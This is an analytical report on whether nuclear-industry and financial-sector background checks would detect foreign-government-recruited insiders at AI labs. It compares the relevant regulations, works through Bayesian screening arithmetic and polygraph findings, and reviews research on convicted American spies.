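# Whether criminal and financial screening can catch state-recruited insiders at AI labs

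## What nuclear and banking background checks look at

Record-based screening means checking a person against existing files, such as identity records, criminal history, credit reports, past employment and references. US law requires some form of it for people who work unescorted inside nuclear power plants, and for much of the staff of banks and securities firms. Some people have proposed that AI labs, the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, adopt the same checks, because a foreign government could try to get a lab's models or methods through someone who works there. If a lab did adopt them and a foreign intelligence service recruited one of its engineers, would the checks show it?

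An engineer in that position is a state-recruited insider, an employee or contractor who uses legitimate access on behalf of a foreign government, whether recruited before or after being hired. Finding such people is ordinarily the job of government counterintelligence, which detects and stops foreign intelligence services using sources that no employer has. Employers screen people using files they can buy, request or ask the FBI to search. The files, and what an employer must do with them, differ a good deal between reactors and banks.

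### The nuclear rule

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the US agency that licenses civilian reactors, uses "access authorization" to mean a plant's approval for a person to enter its protected areas without an escort. The main rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (CFR) is *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* (10 CFR 73.56). *Requirements for criminal history records checks of individuals granted unescorted access* (10 CFR 73.57) governs the fingerprint check.

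Besides people who enter the plant, Section 73.56 covers anyone whose job would let them harm its safety, security or emergency readiness electronically, even remotely. It also covers the armed guards and the officials who decide who gets access. A lab copying the rule would need the provision on electronic access most, since its engineers do most of their work over a network.

The applicant first signs a consent form and discloses a personal history. The plant warns in writing that any one of these is enough to lose access: refusing to sign, falsifying the history, hiding that another plant had denied them access, or failing to report an arrest. The section does not list disqualifying crimes or debts. For everything else, a "reviewing official" at the plant weighs the accumulated information and decides whether it supports a finding that the person is trustworthy and reliable.

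To verify identity, the plant must confirm that the social security number belongs to the applicant and, for a foreign national, that the claimed visa status is correct. When it has fingerprint results, it also compares them with the claimed identity.

The employment check covers the three years before the application, or the time since the applicant turned 18 if shorter. For the most recent year, the plant contacts every employer. For the two years before that, it contacts only the employer for whom the applicant worked longest in each calendar month. It asks for the reason for any termination and whether the firm would hire the person again, and it must find out what the applicant did while unemployed. If a former employer does not answer within three business days, the plant records the lack of response and confirms the job through another source. The plant may therefore confirm that a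 person held a job without learning how they behaved there.

The credit check covers the full report from a national credit agency and a search for misuse of social security numbers. Many applicants who have lived abroad have less than seven years of American credit history. For them, the plant must document its attempts to get information from a relevant body in the other country, but the rule does not require those attempts to succeed for approval. A lab that recruits worldwide would often have applicants in this position.

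The plant may not use the applicant's close relatives or household members as references. References comment on the applicant's reputation for trustworthiness and reliability, and the rule does not specify what period they must cover.

A nuclear plant sends fingerprints through the NRC to the Attorney General, and the FBI's criminal record comes back the same way. The reviewing official must evaluate the entire record, but section 73.57 limits how the plant may use it. A plant may not refuse someone solely because of an arrest more than a year old with no recorded outcome, or an arrest that ended in dismissal or acquittal. It also may not use the record to discriminate by race, religion, national origin, sex or age. The rule forbids using the criminal check as a rough measure of foreign loyalty. Applicants can see the record and have at least ten days to begin challenging it.

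Apart from references and anything former employers volunteer, the steps so far rely on records. The remaining steps assess the person directly. A licensed psychologist or psychiatrist gives a standardised test for signs of personality disturbance or mental illness that might affect reliability. Anyone whose scores cross preset thresholds gets a clinical interview, as does anyone in a critical job regardless of score. The rule does not require the clinician to assess loyalty.

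Behavioural observation begins after approval. Everyone in the programme must report questionable conduct by anyone else in it. They are trained and examined on this, with a refresher about every twelve months. Supervisors review each person once a year and interview those they do not see often enough to judge. Staff must also promptly report their own arrests, charges and court appearances. These duties apply every working day, and a lab that copied only the record checks would omit them.

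A nuclear plant must update each worker's criminal history and re-evaluate their credit history at least every five years, or every three years for people in sensitive jobs. This group includes reactor operators, armed officers, managers who grant access, and administrators who run or secure the plant's computer networks. They must also repeat the psychological assessment at least every five years. Of these jobs, network administrator has the clearest counterpart at an AI lab.

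The NRC may soon loosen some of these checks. Its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June under an executive order to cut regulatory burden, would drop the repeat credit check because the NRC considers criminal updates and observation by colleagues better at catching later problems. It would also end the annual supervisory review for people whose supervisors already see them regularly. Plants that enrol in the FBI's Rap Back service, which automatically reports new arrests of people whose fingerprints are on file, could run fewer scheduled criminal checks. Rap Back is a form of continuous vetting, meaning automated record checks that continue after a person is cleared. The proposal also refers to reporting access data to the FBI's Threat Screening Center, which keeps the federal terrorism watchlist. Section 73.56 does not describe this step. The proposal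 appears to have been still pending when the NRC finalised a separate licensing rule, which it called the first major change to reactor regulations since the executive order, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

### The finance rules

Finance has no single programme like access authorization. Banks and securities firms follow separate rules, and the best known is a prohibition that leaves the checking largely to the employer.

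Section 19 of the Federal Deposit Insurance Act bars insured banks from employing anyone convicted of a crime of dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering unless the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) consents in writing. Entering a pretrial diversion programme for such a crime also counts. Dishonesty here means cheating or defrauding someone, or wrongfully taking another's property. Banks must make a reasonable inquiry into an applicant's past, but section 19 does not require anything like the nuclear industry's series of checks with employers, referees and psychologists.

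Congress narrowed the bar in December 2022 with the Fair Hiring in Banking Act. Most offences now stop counting seven years after they occurred, or five years after the person's release from prison. People who offended at 21 or younger wait only thirty months from sentencing. Minor offences such as shoplifting or using a fake identity card stop counting after a year, and sealed or expunged records no longer count. These exceptions do not cover certain serious financial crimes, including bank fraud and embezzlement by bank staff. For those, the FDIC cannot consent for ten years unless the sentencing court approves.

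A federal conviction for trade-secret theft, or stealing a company's valuable confidential information, would probably fall under section 19 because the crime involves taking someone else's property. Section 19 would then bar the thief from later jobs at banks, but it does not apply to anyone who has not been convicted.

Rule 17f-2 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator, requires brokers, dealers, transfer agents and clearing agencies to fingerprint their partners, directors, officers and employees and send the prints to the Attorney General. It exempts staff who do not sell securities, do not regularly handle securities, money or the original books, and do not supervise people who do. The Securities Exchange Act, rather than the rule, sets the "statutory disqualifications", which include any felony conviction in the previous ten years, certain misdemeanours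 involving money or securities, and regulators' orders barring a person from the industry.

The rule closest to a nuclear background investigation is Rule 3110(e) of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, overseen by the SEC. It requires a firm to investigate the good character, business reputation, qualifications and experience of anyone it wants to register as a broker. If the person has been registered before, the firm must review the notice that the last employer filed when the person left. Within thirty days of filing the person's registration form, which includes ten years of employment history, the firm must also verify the form and search reasonably available public records. The rule doesn't require a psychological test or a repeat investigation every five years, but registered brokers must keep the form up to date, which can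 include adding a new criminal charge.

| Check | Source | How far back | What disqualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear: identity | Social security and visa records, fingerprints | No period | Falsified personal information is sufficient cause |
| Nuclear: employment | Employers, schools, military service | 3 years | No fixed list; reviewing official decides |
| Nuclear: credit | National credit agency; foreign bodies if US history is short | Full credit history | No fixed list; reviewing official decides |
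| Nuclear: references | People outside the family and household | No set period | No fixed list; reviewing official decides |
| Nuclear: criminal record | FBI, by fingerprint | Entire record | No fixed list; old arrests without an outcome, dismissals and acquittals cannot suffice alone |
| Nuclear: psychological assessment | Standardised test, sometimes an interview | Present condition | No fixed list; reviewing official decides |
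| Nuclear: observation | Colleagues and supervisors | Continuous, with yearly review | Conduct that gives reason to doubt reliability |
| Nuclear: re-checks | FBI and credit records; psychological test for sensitive jobs | Every 5 years, or 3 for sensitive jobs (psychological test every 5) | No fixed list; reviewing official decides |
| Banks: section 19 | Criminal record, through the bank's own inquiry | For most offences, 7 years from the offence or 5 from release | Conviction or diversion for dishonesty, breach of trust or money laundering |
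| Securities firms: SEC Rule 17f-2 | FBI, by fingerprint | Felonies count for 10 years | Statutory disqualification under the Exchange Act |
| Securities firms: FINRA Rule 3110(e) | Last firm's departure notice, registration form, public records | 10 years of employment on the form | Statutory disqualification; otherwise the firm judges character |

### The harms behind the rules

The NRC built its programme around sabotage and the theft of nuclear material. Section 73.57 dates from 1987. According to the NRC's *Access Authorization* page, the agency put more emphasis on the trustworthiness of people with unescorted access after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its security orders of those years called for more thorough employee background investigations, according to the Federal Register (2009) notice of the rule that produced the present section 73.56. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 amended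 the statute behind the fingerprint check, and the NRC later applied the change to research and other non-power reactors as well.

A separate set of NRC rules on fitness for duty covers drugs, alcohol, fatigue and any other impairment that could make a worker unsafe. These rules also use the terms "trustworthy" and "reliable", which need careful interpretation partly because, at a nuclear plant, they concern both the operator who drinks and the one who might deliberately open the wrong valve.

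Neither section 73.56 nor section 73.57 mentions espionage. Section 73.56's stated objective is high assurance that people do not pose an unreasonable risk to public health and safety or to "the common defense and security". The only specific danger it names is radiological sabotage, a deliberate act at the plant that could expose the public to radiation. "Common defense and security" is broad enough that a plant could refuse someone it suspected of spying. But no step in the rule is designed to detect spying, so the plant would have to rely on a colleague noticing something.

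The nuclear rules come closest to an AI lab's problem in their treatment of Safeguards Information, sensitive but unclassified material about how plants protect themselves. Section 73.57 requires the FBI fingerprint check for access to it. But when the NRC proposed in June 2026 to let licensees handle this material on networked computers, it argued partly that the design basis threat, the standard attack a plant must be able to defeat, focuses on non-state actors. So even when protecting this information, the agency plans mainly against terrorists and criminals, while an AI lab worried about espionage would be planning against a government.

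Background checks in finance aim to protect money. Section 19 protects insured banks and their depositors from people with a record of cheating or stealing. Congress added the fingerprint requirement for securities firms in 1975, when brokerages were losing large numbers of stock certificates to theft. FINRA's rule protects customers from brokers with a bad history. None of these rules mentions espionage, although a spy with a recent felony conviction would fall under the securities disqualification.

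Neither regime includes a foreign-tie review, which is a check of a person's foreign employers, businesses, funding, travel and contacts. The nuclear rule covers visa verification and searches for credit records abroad, but only to check the applicant's identity and finances. Section 73.56 leaves the contents of the personal history form partly to the plant, so a plant could add questions about foreign contacts, but it does not have to. Government security clearances, by contrast, do include such questions.

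### How a state gets an insider

Governments get people inside companies by placing them, recruiting them or rewarding those who come forward.

Placement means that a government, or someone working for it, has an agent apply for the job. If the agent uses a false name and a stolen or invented identity, the identity check, fingerprints and calls to former employers could each expose the fraud. But the agent may also be a real graduate with real references who applies under their own name, having already agreed to work for an intelligence service. Their documents are genuine, and the employer does not know about the agreement.

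A foreign intelligence service may recruit an employee who was not working for it when hired. It might approach them at a conference, through a former classmate or with a paid consulting request that grows by stages. It may offer money, appeal to patriotism or put pressure on relatives in its own country. Pre-employment checks can't detect this recruitment because it hasn't happened yet. Only the steps that continue after hiring could help detect it.

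A volunteer first decides to take the employer's technology, then looks for a government that will pay for it or starts a company abroad and seeks state money. One place to apply is a talent programme, a state-backed scheme, often Chinese, that pays experts abroad to bring their skills home. Joining one is not in itself spying, and many participants have taken nothing from an employer. But an engineer can apply without ever being approached by an intelligence officer, and may have copied the files before any official reads the application.

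These routes overlap in practice, since a volunteer can become a regular agent and outsiders often cannot tell who approached whom. An insider may have a clean history whichever route they took, with nothing disqualifying in their identity, criminal, credit, employment or reference files. An agent placed under a false name is the most likely to lack a clean history, because the false name must also pass the check.

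## Why a recruit with a clean record passes: the argument and its arithmetic

The argument that record checks would miss a state-recruited insider starts from how foreign intelligence services get people inside companies. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Records show past conduct, and only the conduct that a court, lender, employer or other body wrote down.
2. Foreign intelligence services prefer people who will pass the employer's checks.
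3. Many insiders start working for a foreign government only after the employer has hired them.
4. So a records check at hiring examines the wrong thing, and often at the wrong time.

That records show past conduct is true almost by definition. The claims about what services prefer and when insiders turn are empirical, and evidence could overturn either. The argument also needs an assumption that people seldom state: debts and convictions must be about as common among future spies as among their colleagues. If future spies had far more of them, a credit report would be a useful warning even though it contains nothing about foreign governments. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) raised a similar doubt about lie-detector tests for job applicants, asking whether past drug use predicts spying. (The Council, a US scientific advisory body, is unrelated to the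 nuclear regulator that shares its initials.)

The claim that services prefer recruits who will pass screening rests mostly on expert judgement. *I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach about managing AI systems, describes personnel security as an arms race in which intelligent adversaries adapt to the defender's measures. The preference is plausible when a service is choosing a graduate to send into a lab, since it can pick one with no debts or convictions. It is less plausible when the service has little choice. If only a handful of engineers know a particular method, the service may have to approach one with debts or a conviction, and it can't choose who volunteers.

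There is better evidence that insiders turn after hiring. Eric Lang's *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* draws on decades of research at PERSEREC, a US Defense Department centre that studies personnel security. Of more than 200 Americans convicted of spying since the Second World War, all but Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba, appear to have taken government jobs without meaning to spy. Lang infers that the others were rightly cleared at first and developed money problems, grievances or divided loyalties later. But these are only the spies the government caught, and a carefully placed agent may be harder to catch than an employee who turns later. Vetting may also have kept some would-be agents out of government, and they would not appear in the data.

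Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, warn nuclear managers against assuming that background checks will solve the insider problem. One of their cases is Leonid Smirnov, who stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a Russian facility in 1992 after working there for many years. Another is the 2004 robbery of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. Opening the vault required two managers, so the thieves kidnapped both men's families and forced the managers to help take £26 million. One manager was later charged with joining the plot and acquitted. Neither case involved a foreign government, but a government could coerce an employee in the same way, and nothing in the employee's past would reveal it.

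### A worked example with hypothetical numbers

Suppose an AI lab has 5,000 staff, and 5 of them are spies, meaning insiders recruited by a foreign government. The lab runs a records check that flags 5% of its 4,995 loyal staff, or about 250 people, perhaps for a large unpaid debt or an old conviction.

The value of the check depends on how often it flags spies. If it flags 5% of spies and 5% of other staff, the lab learns nothing from a flag, because a flagged person has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being a spy as anyone else on the staff.

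Now suppose the check flags 20% of spies. Its likelihood ratio is 20% divided by 5%, or 4, meaning it flags a spy four times as often as a loyal person. It flags about 251 people, of whom 1 is a spy, and the other 4 spies pass.

Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The odds after a flag equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Before the check, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 5 to 4,995, or 1 to 999. Multiplying by the likelihood ratio of 4 gives 4 to 999, or about 1 to 250.

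Passing the check gives the lab even less information. Of the roughly 4,750 people who pass, 4 are spies, so passing lowers the chance that someone is a spy only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,190. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) treats thorough vetting that flags few people, together with strong deterrence, as evidence for a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe). But it also describes foreign agents as "difficult to catch". With a check like the one in this example, a short list of flagged staff would be weak evidence, because most spies would not be on it.

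The table varies the number of spies and how often the check flags them. The check always flags 5% of loyal staff. The fractions are averages over many such labs.

| Spies among 5,000 staff | Share of spies flagged | Likelihood ratio | Loyal staff flagged | Spies flagged | Spies missed | Chance that a flagged person is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 0.5 | 250 | 0.13 | 4.88 | 1 in 1,999 |
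| 5 | 5% | 1 | 250 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 5 | 20% | 4 | 250 | 1 | 4 | 1 in 251 |
| 5 | 50% | 10 | 250 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 in 101 |
| 5 | 100% | 20 | 250 | 5 | 0 | 1 in 51 |
| 1 | 20% | 4 | 250 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 in 1,251 |
| 50 | 20% | 4 | 248 | 10 | 40 | 1 in 26 |

The ratio could be below 1 if services choose people with spotless files. Spies would then have cleaner records than their colleagues, and a flag would be slight evidence of loyalty. A check that flags 5% of loyal staff can't have a ratio above 20, because it can flag at most 100% of spies. Even at 20, it would flag 50 loyal people for every spy.

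If more of the staff are spies, a flagged person is more likely to be one, but the check still misses four out of five spies. The lab could also raise that likelihood by flagging fewer loyal people. If the check flagged only 0.5% of them and still caught 20% of spies, a flagged person would have a 1 in 26 chance of being a spy, but 4 of the 5 spies would still pass.

A weak check can be useful if a better one follows it. If investigators applied a second, independent test with a likelihood ratio of 50 to the 251 flagged people, anyone who failed both would have about a 1 in 6 chance of being a spy. The National Research Council pointed out that doctors who screen with an imperfect test usually have a more accurate one to follow it, but that no such follow-up existed for the polygraph. A review of foreign ties might serve as a lab's follow-up.

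### The polygraph comparison

The Council worked through a similar problem with the polygraph, which records heart rate and other physical responses while an examiner asks questions. It imagined testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, and assumed an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That figure was higher than the research on polygraphs justified.

An examiner can set the threshold for failing the test high or low. On a sensitive setting, 8 of the 10 spies fail, along with 1,598 loyal employees. On a cautious setting, only 39 loyal employees fail, but 8 of the 10 spies pass. The likelihood ratio is about 5 on the sensitive setting and about 51 on the cautious one. Someone who fails has roughly a 1 in 200 chance of being a spy on the sensitive setting and 1 in 20 on the cautious one.

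The cautious setting classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, but a test that passed everybody would be right 99.9% of the time. When spies are this rare, overall accuracy is almost no help in judging whether a screen finds them.

The National Research Council found that the number of false positives depends far more on the base rate, the share of spies in the group, than on the test's accuracy or threshold. In its calculations, a test produces about 1,000 times as many false positives per spy caught when 1 person in 1,000 is a spy as when half are. Accuracy has a smaller effect. In an appendix from the National Academies, lowering the accuracy index from 0.90 to 0.60 produces about eight times as many false positives per spy caught when the threshold is set to catch half of the spies.

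Agencies seemed to prefer settings that flagged few people. The Defense Department reported that only 290 of 8,784 people, about 3%, reacted significantly or gave substantive information in its counterintelligence polygraphs. The Council thought most people who posed a serious threat would pass a test run that way, and concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for employee screening. The Energy Department, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, later cut its polygraph screening from more than 20,000 employees to between 2,000 and 2,500, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

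Polygraph examiners ask about spying and credit agencies don't, so it would be surprising if a records check did better than the Council's hypothetical test. Records do have one advantage, because a spy can't alter a court file with polygraph countermeasures such as controlled breathing. But an intelligence service can recruit someone who has no court file.

Checking fewer people can make each flag more likely to identify a spy, if the lab chooses the right group. Suppose 500 of the 5,000 staff have the most sensitive access, and 4 of the 5 spies are among them. Running the same check on only those 500 would flag about 25 loyal people, and a flagged person would have a 1 in 32 chance of being a spy. But the sensitive group is hard to define. Techzine's *Anthropic CEO warns of Chinese spying on AI companies* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said foreign governments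 mainly want algorithmic knowledge, sometimes only a few lines of code. If many researchers know those lines, the group could include much of the lab.

### Nobody knows how many spies there are

The Council noted that nobody knows the true base rate in a screening programme, but thought the rate of major threats in US security agencies was almost certainly far below 1%. It observed that the FBI had caught one major spy among perhaps 100,000 agents in its history. Lang's estimate is also about 1 in 100,000, based on just over 200 convicted spies and more than 20 million people who have held clearances since the Second World War.

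At that rate, a lab of 5,000 would probably have no spies. But both figures count only people the government caught, in workforces it had already vetted. The rate at an AI lab could be much higher if foreign governments badly want its work and it vets its staff less. Prosecutions don't establish the rate either. Splice Today's *America's AI Boom Comes With a National Security Question* mentions the January 2026 conviction of the former Google engineer Linwei Ding on 14 counts. He was guilty of economic espionage, but a thief can commit that crime without having been recruited by a government.

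Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, told the PBD Podcast in October that he was "90%" sure China already had spies in both companies. Infobae's *Un exinvestigador de OpenAI y Anthropic dijo estar “90% seguro* (2026) reports that he said staff discussed the subject internally, sometimes as a joke, though he considered it serious. He named no suspects, warned against a witch hunt and said he was not a security specialist. He also said the companies did not run background checks on employees. According to a South China Morning Post report relayed by 聯合新聞網's *Anthropic前研究員警告：中國在美國兩大AI巨頭安插間諜*, Coxon offered no evidence for his claim, and the policy analyst Paul Triolo called it irresponsible.

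Coxon's 90% confidence that there is at least one spy at each company can be converted into a rough base rate. If each of 5,000 employees has the same small, independent chance of being a spy, 90% confidence in at least one corresponds to an average of about 2.3 spies, or 1 in 2,200 staff. That is a little under half the 1 in 1,000 rate in the worked example. With a likelihood ratio of 4, a flagged person would have about a 1 in 540 chance of being a spy. But this estimate still rests on Coxon's impression. He worked on training models, and his account of office talk does not show that he had seen anything other staff had not.

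According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, Coxon wants mandatory background checks and possibly hiring restrictions like those in aerospace. He also told the podcast that he expected a ban on Chinese citizens, which he found a little sad because they were his friends. The think tank MacroPolo estimates that 38% of the top AI researchers working in the United States come from China. If the lab in the example had the same share, and all 5 of its spies came from China, a screen based on origin would flag 1,900 people to find them. Even in this best case, its likelihood ratio would be about 2.6, lower than the 4 assumed for the records check. It would also miss anyone recruited from another background.

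### What screening might achieve without catching anyone

Defenders of screening can accept all of this and argue that a check works mainly by deterring people. The Council thought polygraphs probably had some deterrent value even when they caught few spies, and that the effect would be stronger if people were unsure how strict the test was. But it was struck by how little scientific evidence there was about what produces deterrence. A records check differs from a polygraph because applicants can see their own files, so someone with a clean history who has agreed to spy knows in advance that the check will find nothing. The check can therefore deter only would-be spies who have something in their files to hide, or who wrongly believe that it reaches further than it does.

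Lang reports some evidence that re-checks change behaviour. People with Top Secret clearances faced a new investigation every five years, and some convicted spies said they had treated the gap as an opportunity, in some cases spying more intensively and planning to leave before the next investigation. They evidently feared the investigation, but they responded by changing their timing. The five-year re-check in the nuclear rule would leave a similar gap. A test's reputation for accuracy can also weaken security. The Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax other precautions, and found a widespread belief among officials that anyone who passed was "cleared".

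Screening might also remove people whose debts would let an intelligence service bribe them. The claim in *AI Security Priorities* (2026) that ordinary background checks cannot identify financial vulnerability to blackmail is too strong for checks that include a full credit report, as the nuclear one does, though the report might miss a private loan or a gambling debt. A debt check helps only if future spies are in debt more often than other staff, the debt already exists when the lab checks, and the lab acts on it. Lang's account suggests that many money problems start after hiring. If so, repeating the credit check would matter more than doing it once, but US nuclear regulators now propose to drop the repeat check.

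A related argument is that excluding risky people leaves foreign services with fewer people to recruit. In the worked example, the check flags 1 of 5 spies. If the lab had run it on applicants and turned away everyone it flagged, it would have expected 4 spies instead of 5, but would also have rejected about 250 loyal people. If recruitments happen independently, the chance of having at least one spy would fall only from about 99% to 98%. The reduction is larger when spies are rare. If the lab would otherwise expect an average of 0.5 spies, the same check cuts the chance from about 39% to 33%. Both estimates assume that the service doesn't simply recruit somebody else, but a service that needs only one insider has thousands of remaining employees to approach.

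Those 250 rejections also do harm, though the Council thought false alarms were less harmful before hiring than after, because applicants don't yet hold secrets or critical skills. The harm is greater when the skills are rare, as with nuclear physicists and probably experienced AI researchers. If a lab ran the check on current staff, it might leave loyal people under suspicion for a long time. The CIA once had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, and the officers affected were in effect suspended, sometimes for years.

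The argument about the difficulty of placing an agent is the strongest of these replies, but only for some agents. According to *AI Security Priorities*, foreign governments are trying to reach US AI technology through deceptive remote hiring as well as by recruiting insiders. Identity and employment checks could catch many applicants who use false names while flagging few honest ones, so the likelihood ratio for this type of agent could be far above 4. To place an agent who applies under their own name, the service mainly needs time to find a willing graduate and wait for a job offer. Screening would deter that kind of placement only if willing graduates with clean histories were scarce.

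## What studies of known spies found in their records

The worked example assumed that a records check would flag 20% of spies and 5% of loyal staff. To replace those guesses, a researcher would need to know what spies' files contained when they were hired and how often the same things appeared in loyal colleagues' files. PERSEREC, the Defense Department centre whose research Lang drew on, has studied known spies closely, but its reports compare them with one another, not with loyal colleagues.

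*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) is the centre's fullest report. It covers 209 people, grouped by when they began spying. Some were convicted of espionage or a closely related crime. Others defected, died or pleaded to a lesser charge, but there was clear evidence of what they had done. PERSEREC's coders worked from press accounts, biographies and other researchers' case histories, so many entries are blank. Herbig reports only simple percentages because 209 cases are too few for more complex analysis.

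Two features of the data limit what an AI lab can learn from them. First, everyone in the study is an American citizen, so Herbig leaves out Yu Xin Kang, a Chinese national who carried documents to Beijing for a spy who is in the database. Second, most of the 209 gave a foreign government national defence information, usually classified. The share was 94% among those who began before 1980 and 78% among those who began from 1990 onwards. The others leaked to the press, broke export controls, worked as unregistered foreign agents or committed economic espionage, which is the crime closest to what a lab fears.

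*Espionage Against the United States by American Citizens 1947-2001* (Herbig and Wiskoff, 2002), an earlier PERSEREC report, covers 150 spies. The 2017 report's figures supersede its figures where both measure the same thing, but the earlier report has more detail on how volunteers differ from recruits.

### Volunteers and recruits

| | Began 1947–1979 | Began 1980–1989 | Began 1990–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
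| People in the study | 68 | 74 | 67 |
| Volunteered | 51% | 64% | 59% |
| Recruited by a foreign intelligence service | 39% | 20% | 24% |
| Recruited by family or friends | 10% | 16% | 17% |
| Aged 40 or over when they began | 24% | 24% | 51% |
| No security clearance when they began | 18% | 28% | 43% |
| Money the only or main motive | 44% | 63% | 37% |
| Had foreign relatives | 53% | 24% | 46% |
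| Had foreign business or professional ties | 18% | 19% | 58% |

Herbig knew how 207 of the 209 began spying: 120 volunteered, foreign intelligence services recruited 57, and relatives or friends recruited 30. This weakens one part of the argument against screening, because most known cases were volunteers, and a service cannot choose its volunteers. Records checks should work best, if they work at all, against volunteers with money trouble.

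The true share of volunteers is probably lower than 120 in 207, because volunteers are easier to catch. Their most common first step was to contact a foreign embassy, and the FBI watches the embassies most likely to be interested. In the 2002 data, the authorities stopped 38% of volunteers before they passed anything, but only 1 of the 32 people recruited by a foreign service. If the authorities eventually catch 60% of volunteers and 30% of recruits, for example, the 120 known volunteers and 57 known recruits would imply true totals of 200 and 190.

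The spies recruited by intelligence services also look more like the people an AI lab would worry about. Their median age was 38, compared with 30 for volunteers, and 42% worked in scientific or professional jobs. Herbig and Wiskoff take this to mean that services seek out experienced people who are well placed to supply information. But 30 of the 32 recruits spied for the Soviet bloc, so the pattern may partly reflect how Soviet-bloc services recruited.

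The changes over time also need careful interpretation. The 1980s figures reflect a wave of young enlisted men who tried to sell secrets and mostly failed. The share of spies without clearances rose from 18% to 43%, partly because Herbig counted more kinds of offence. Of the 62 people without a clearance over the whole period, 21 had an accomplice who held one.

### When they turned

Lang's claim that only Ana Montes took a government job intending to spy does not fit the centre's case histories. US prosecutors allege that Cuban intelligence recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, while she was a graduate student, and that she then recruited Montes. From 1989 Velazquez worked for the Transportation Department, the foreign aid agency and the State Department. She now lives in Sweden, out of reach of extradition, and has not been tried. Kendall Myers was teaching part-time for the State Department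 when a Cuban official recruited him and his wife and told him to find a job with access to secrets. He became a State Department analyst in 1985 and pleaded guilty in 2009.

These spies had something to hide when they applied, but little of it was in their records. According to Velazquez's indictment, she and Montes went to Cuba for training in 1985 by flying to Madrid and then travelling through Prague on false passports. A check of their real passports would have shown the trip to Spain but not the one to Cuba.

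James Fondren's case falls between placement and later recruitment. After retiring from the Air Force he became a consultant, and from the late 1990s he wrote papers for a man in China whom the press later identified as an intelligence officer. A friend, Tai-Shen Kuo, passed on the payments. Fondren returned to government work in 2001, regained his Top Secret clearance and kept writing the papers, now using classified material. A jury convicted him in 2009. His employment history would have shown a genuine business, and only someone who asked about its clients would have learned that Kuo was the only one.

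Even with these additions, people who joined in order to spy are a small minority of known cases. Herbig and Wiskoff concluded that very few people apply for access to classified information intending to betray it, and that the government would do better to focus on re-checking experienced staff. *I'm Sorry Dave* likewise claims that most insiders of every kind, including fraudsters and saboteurs, turn after joining. The ages in the table also fit this pattern, since half of those who began spying since 1990 were 40 or over. People that age have usually worked for many years, though not necessarily for the same employer.

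Placed agents may still be more common than the known cases suggest, because they can remain publicly unidentified for decades. Myers spied for about thirty years. Prosecutors did not unseal the Velazquez indictment until 2013, thirty years after her alleged recruitment.

The delay before spies are caught also affects Herbig's finding that the share who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the earliest group to 18% in the latest. Some of this fall, which she treats as good news for counterespionage, is probably an artefact. Someone who began in 2005 and was still spying undetected in 2015 is not in the data, whereas the spies of the 1960s have had half a century to be discovered.

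### Debt at hiring and debt that came later

Money trouble is the warning sign that a credit check could plausibly detect. Herbig found reports that 68 of the 209 people (33%) had trouble with debt in the six months before they began spying. Herbig also lists 22 people under financial irresponsibility, and an immediate financial crisis seems to have prompted the spying in 16 cases. These categories overlap, so the counts cannot be added together.

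All of these figures describe people's finances when they started spying. That is close to what a credit check at hiring would have found if they began in their first year at work, but we can infer almost nothing about the original check if they began in their fifteenth. In 1958, a Soviet officer stopped Nelson Drummond, a US Navy clerk, on a London street and offered him £250, already knowing that he was chronically in debt. A credit report from that year might have shown his debts, but one from the year he enlisted would have helped only if he already owed the money.

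Several common pressures usually arise after hiring. Nineteen of the 209 had separated or divorced in the six months before they began spying, 20 had marital problems and 20 had started an affair. At least some of the debts probably resulted from these events, in which case no check at hiring could have found them.

Money was the only or main motive for 102 of the spies, but only 68 spies had reported debt trouble. Even if all 68 were among the 102, the other 34 spied for money without any reported debt trouble. A credit report would not show that someone without debt trouble wants to be richer.

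There is less evidence that foreign services use employees' secrets or debts to force them to spy. Coercion was the only or main motive for five people, all of whom began spying before 1980. It may still happen, since people rarely disclose that they are being blackmailed, but it is a weak basis for a screening programme.

### Foreign ties

Spies who began since 1990 differ most from earlier ones in their foreign ties, which the nuclear and financial checks do not cover. Of these recent spies, 58% had business or professional relationships abroad, about three times the share in either earlier group. About a third were naturalised citizens.

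In Herbig and Wiskoff's 2002 report, 84% of the 32 spies whom a foreign service recruited had foreign attachments, compared with about a third of those who volunteered. Herbig and Wiskoff define foreign attachments as relatives, emotional bonds or business connections.

Herbig and Wiskoff also found that foreign services recruited two-fifths of the spies with foreign attachments and 6% of those without. Because everyone in that comparison was a spy, it shows that foreign ties affected how people came to spy, but not how many people with such ties ever do. Herbig and Wiskoff say the pattern does not cast doubt on the reliability of citizens with foreign connections, and suggests only that foreign services may approach them more often.

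A lab would need to know how common the same ties are among its loyal staff. Naturalised citizens made up 17% of the spies in 2002 and 3.8% of the US population, but that comparison can overstate the signal. Agencies that need linguists and regional experts employ more people with foreign backgrounds than the country at large, and AI labs employ a great many. If 60% of a lab's loyal staff and 84% of its spies had a foreign relative or professional contact, the likelihood ratio would be 1.4, and a review that flagged everyone with such a tie would flag about 3,000 of the 5,000 staff. To be useful, the review would have to look at what each tie involved, as in Fondren's case.

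### Warning signs at work

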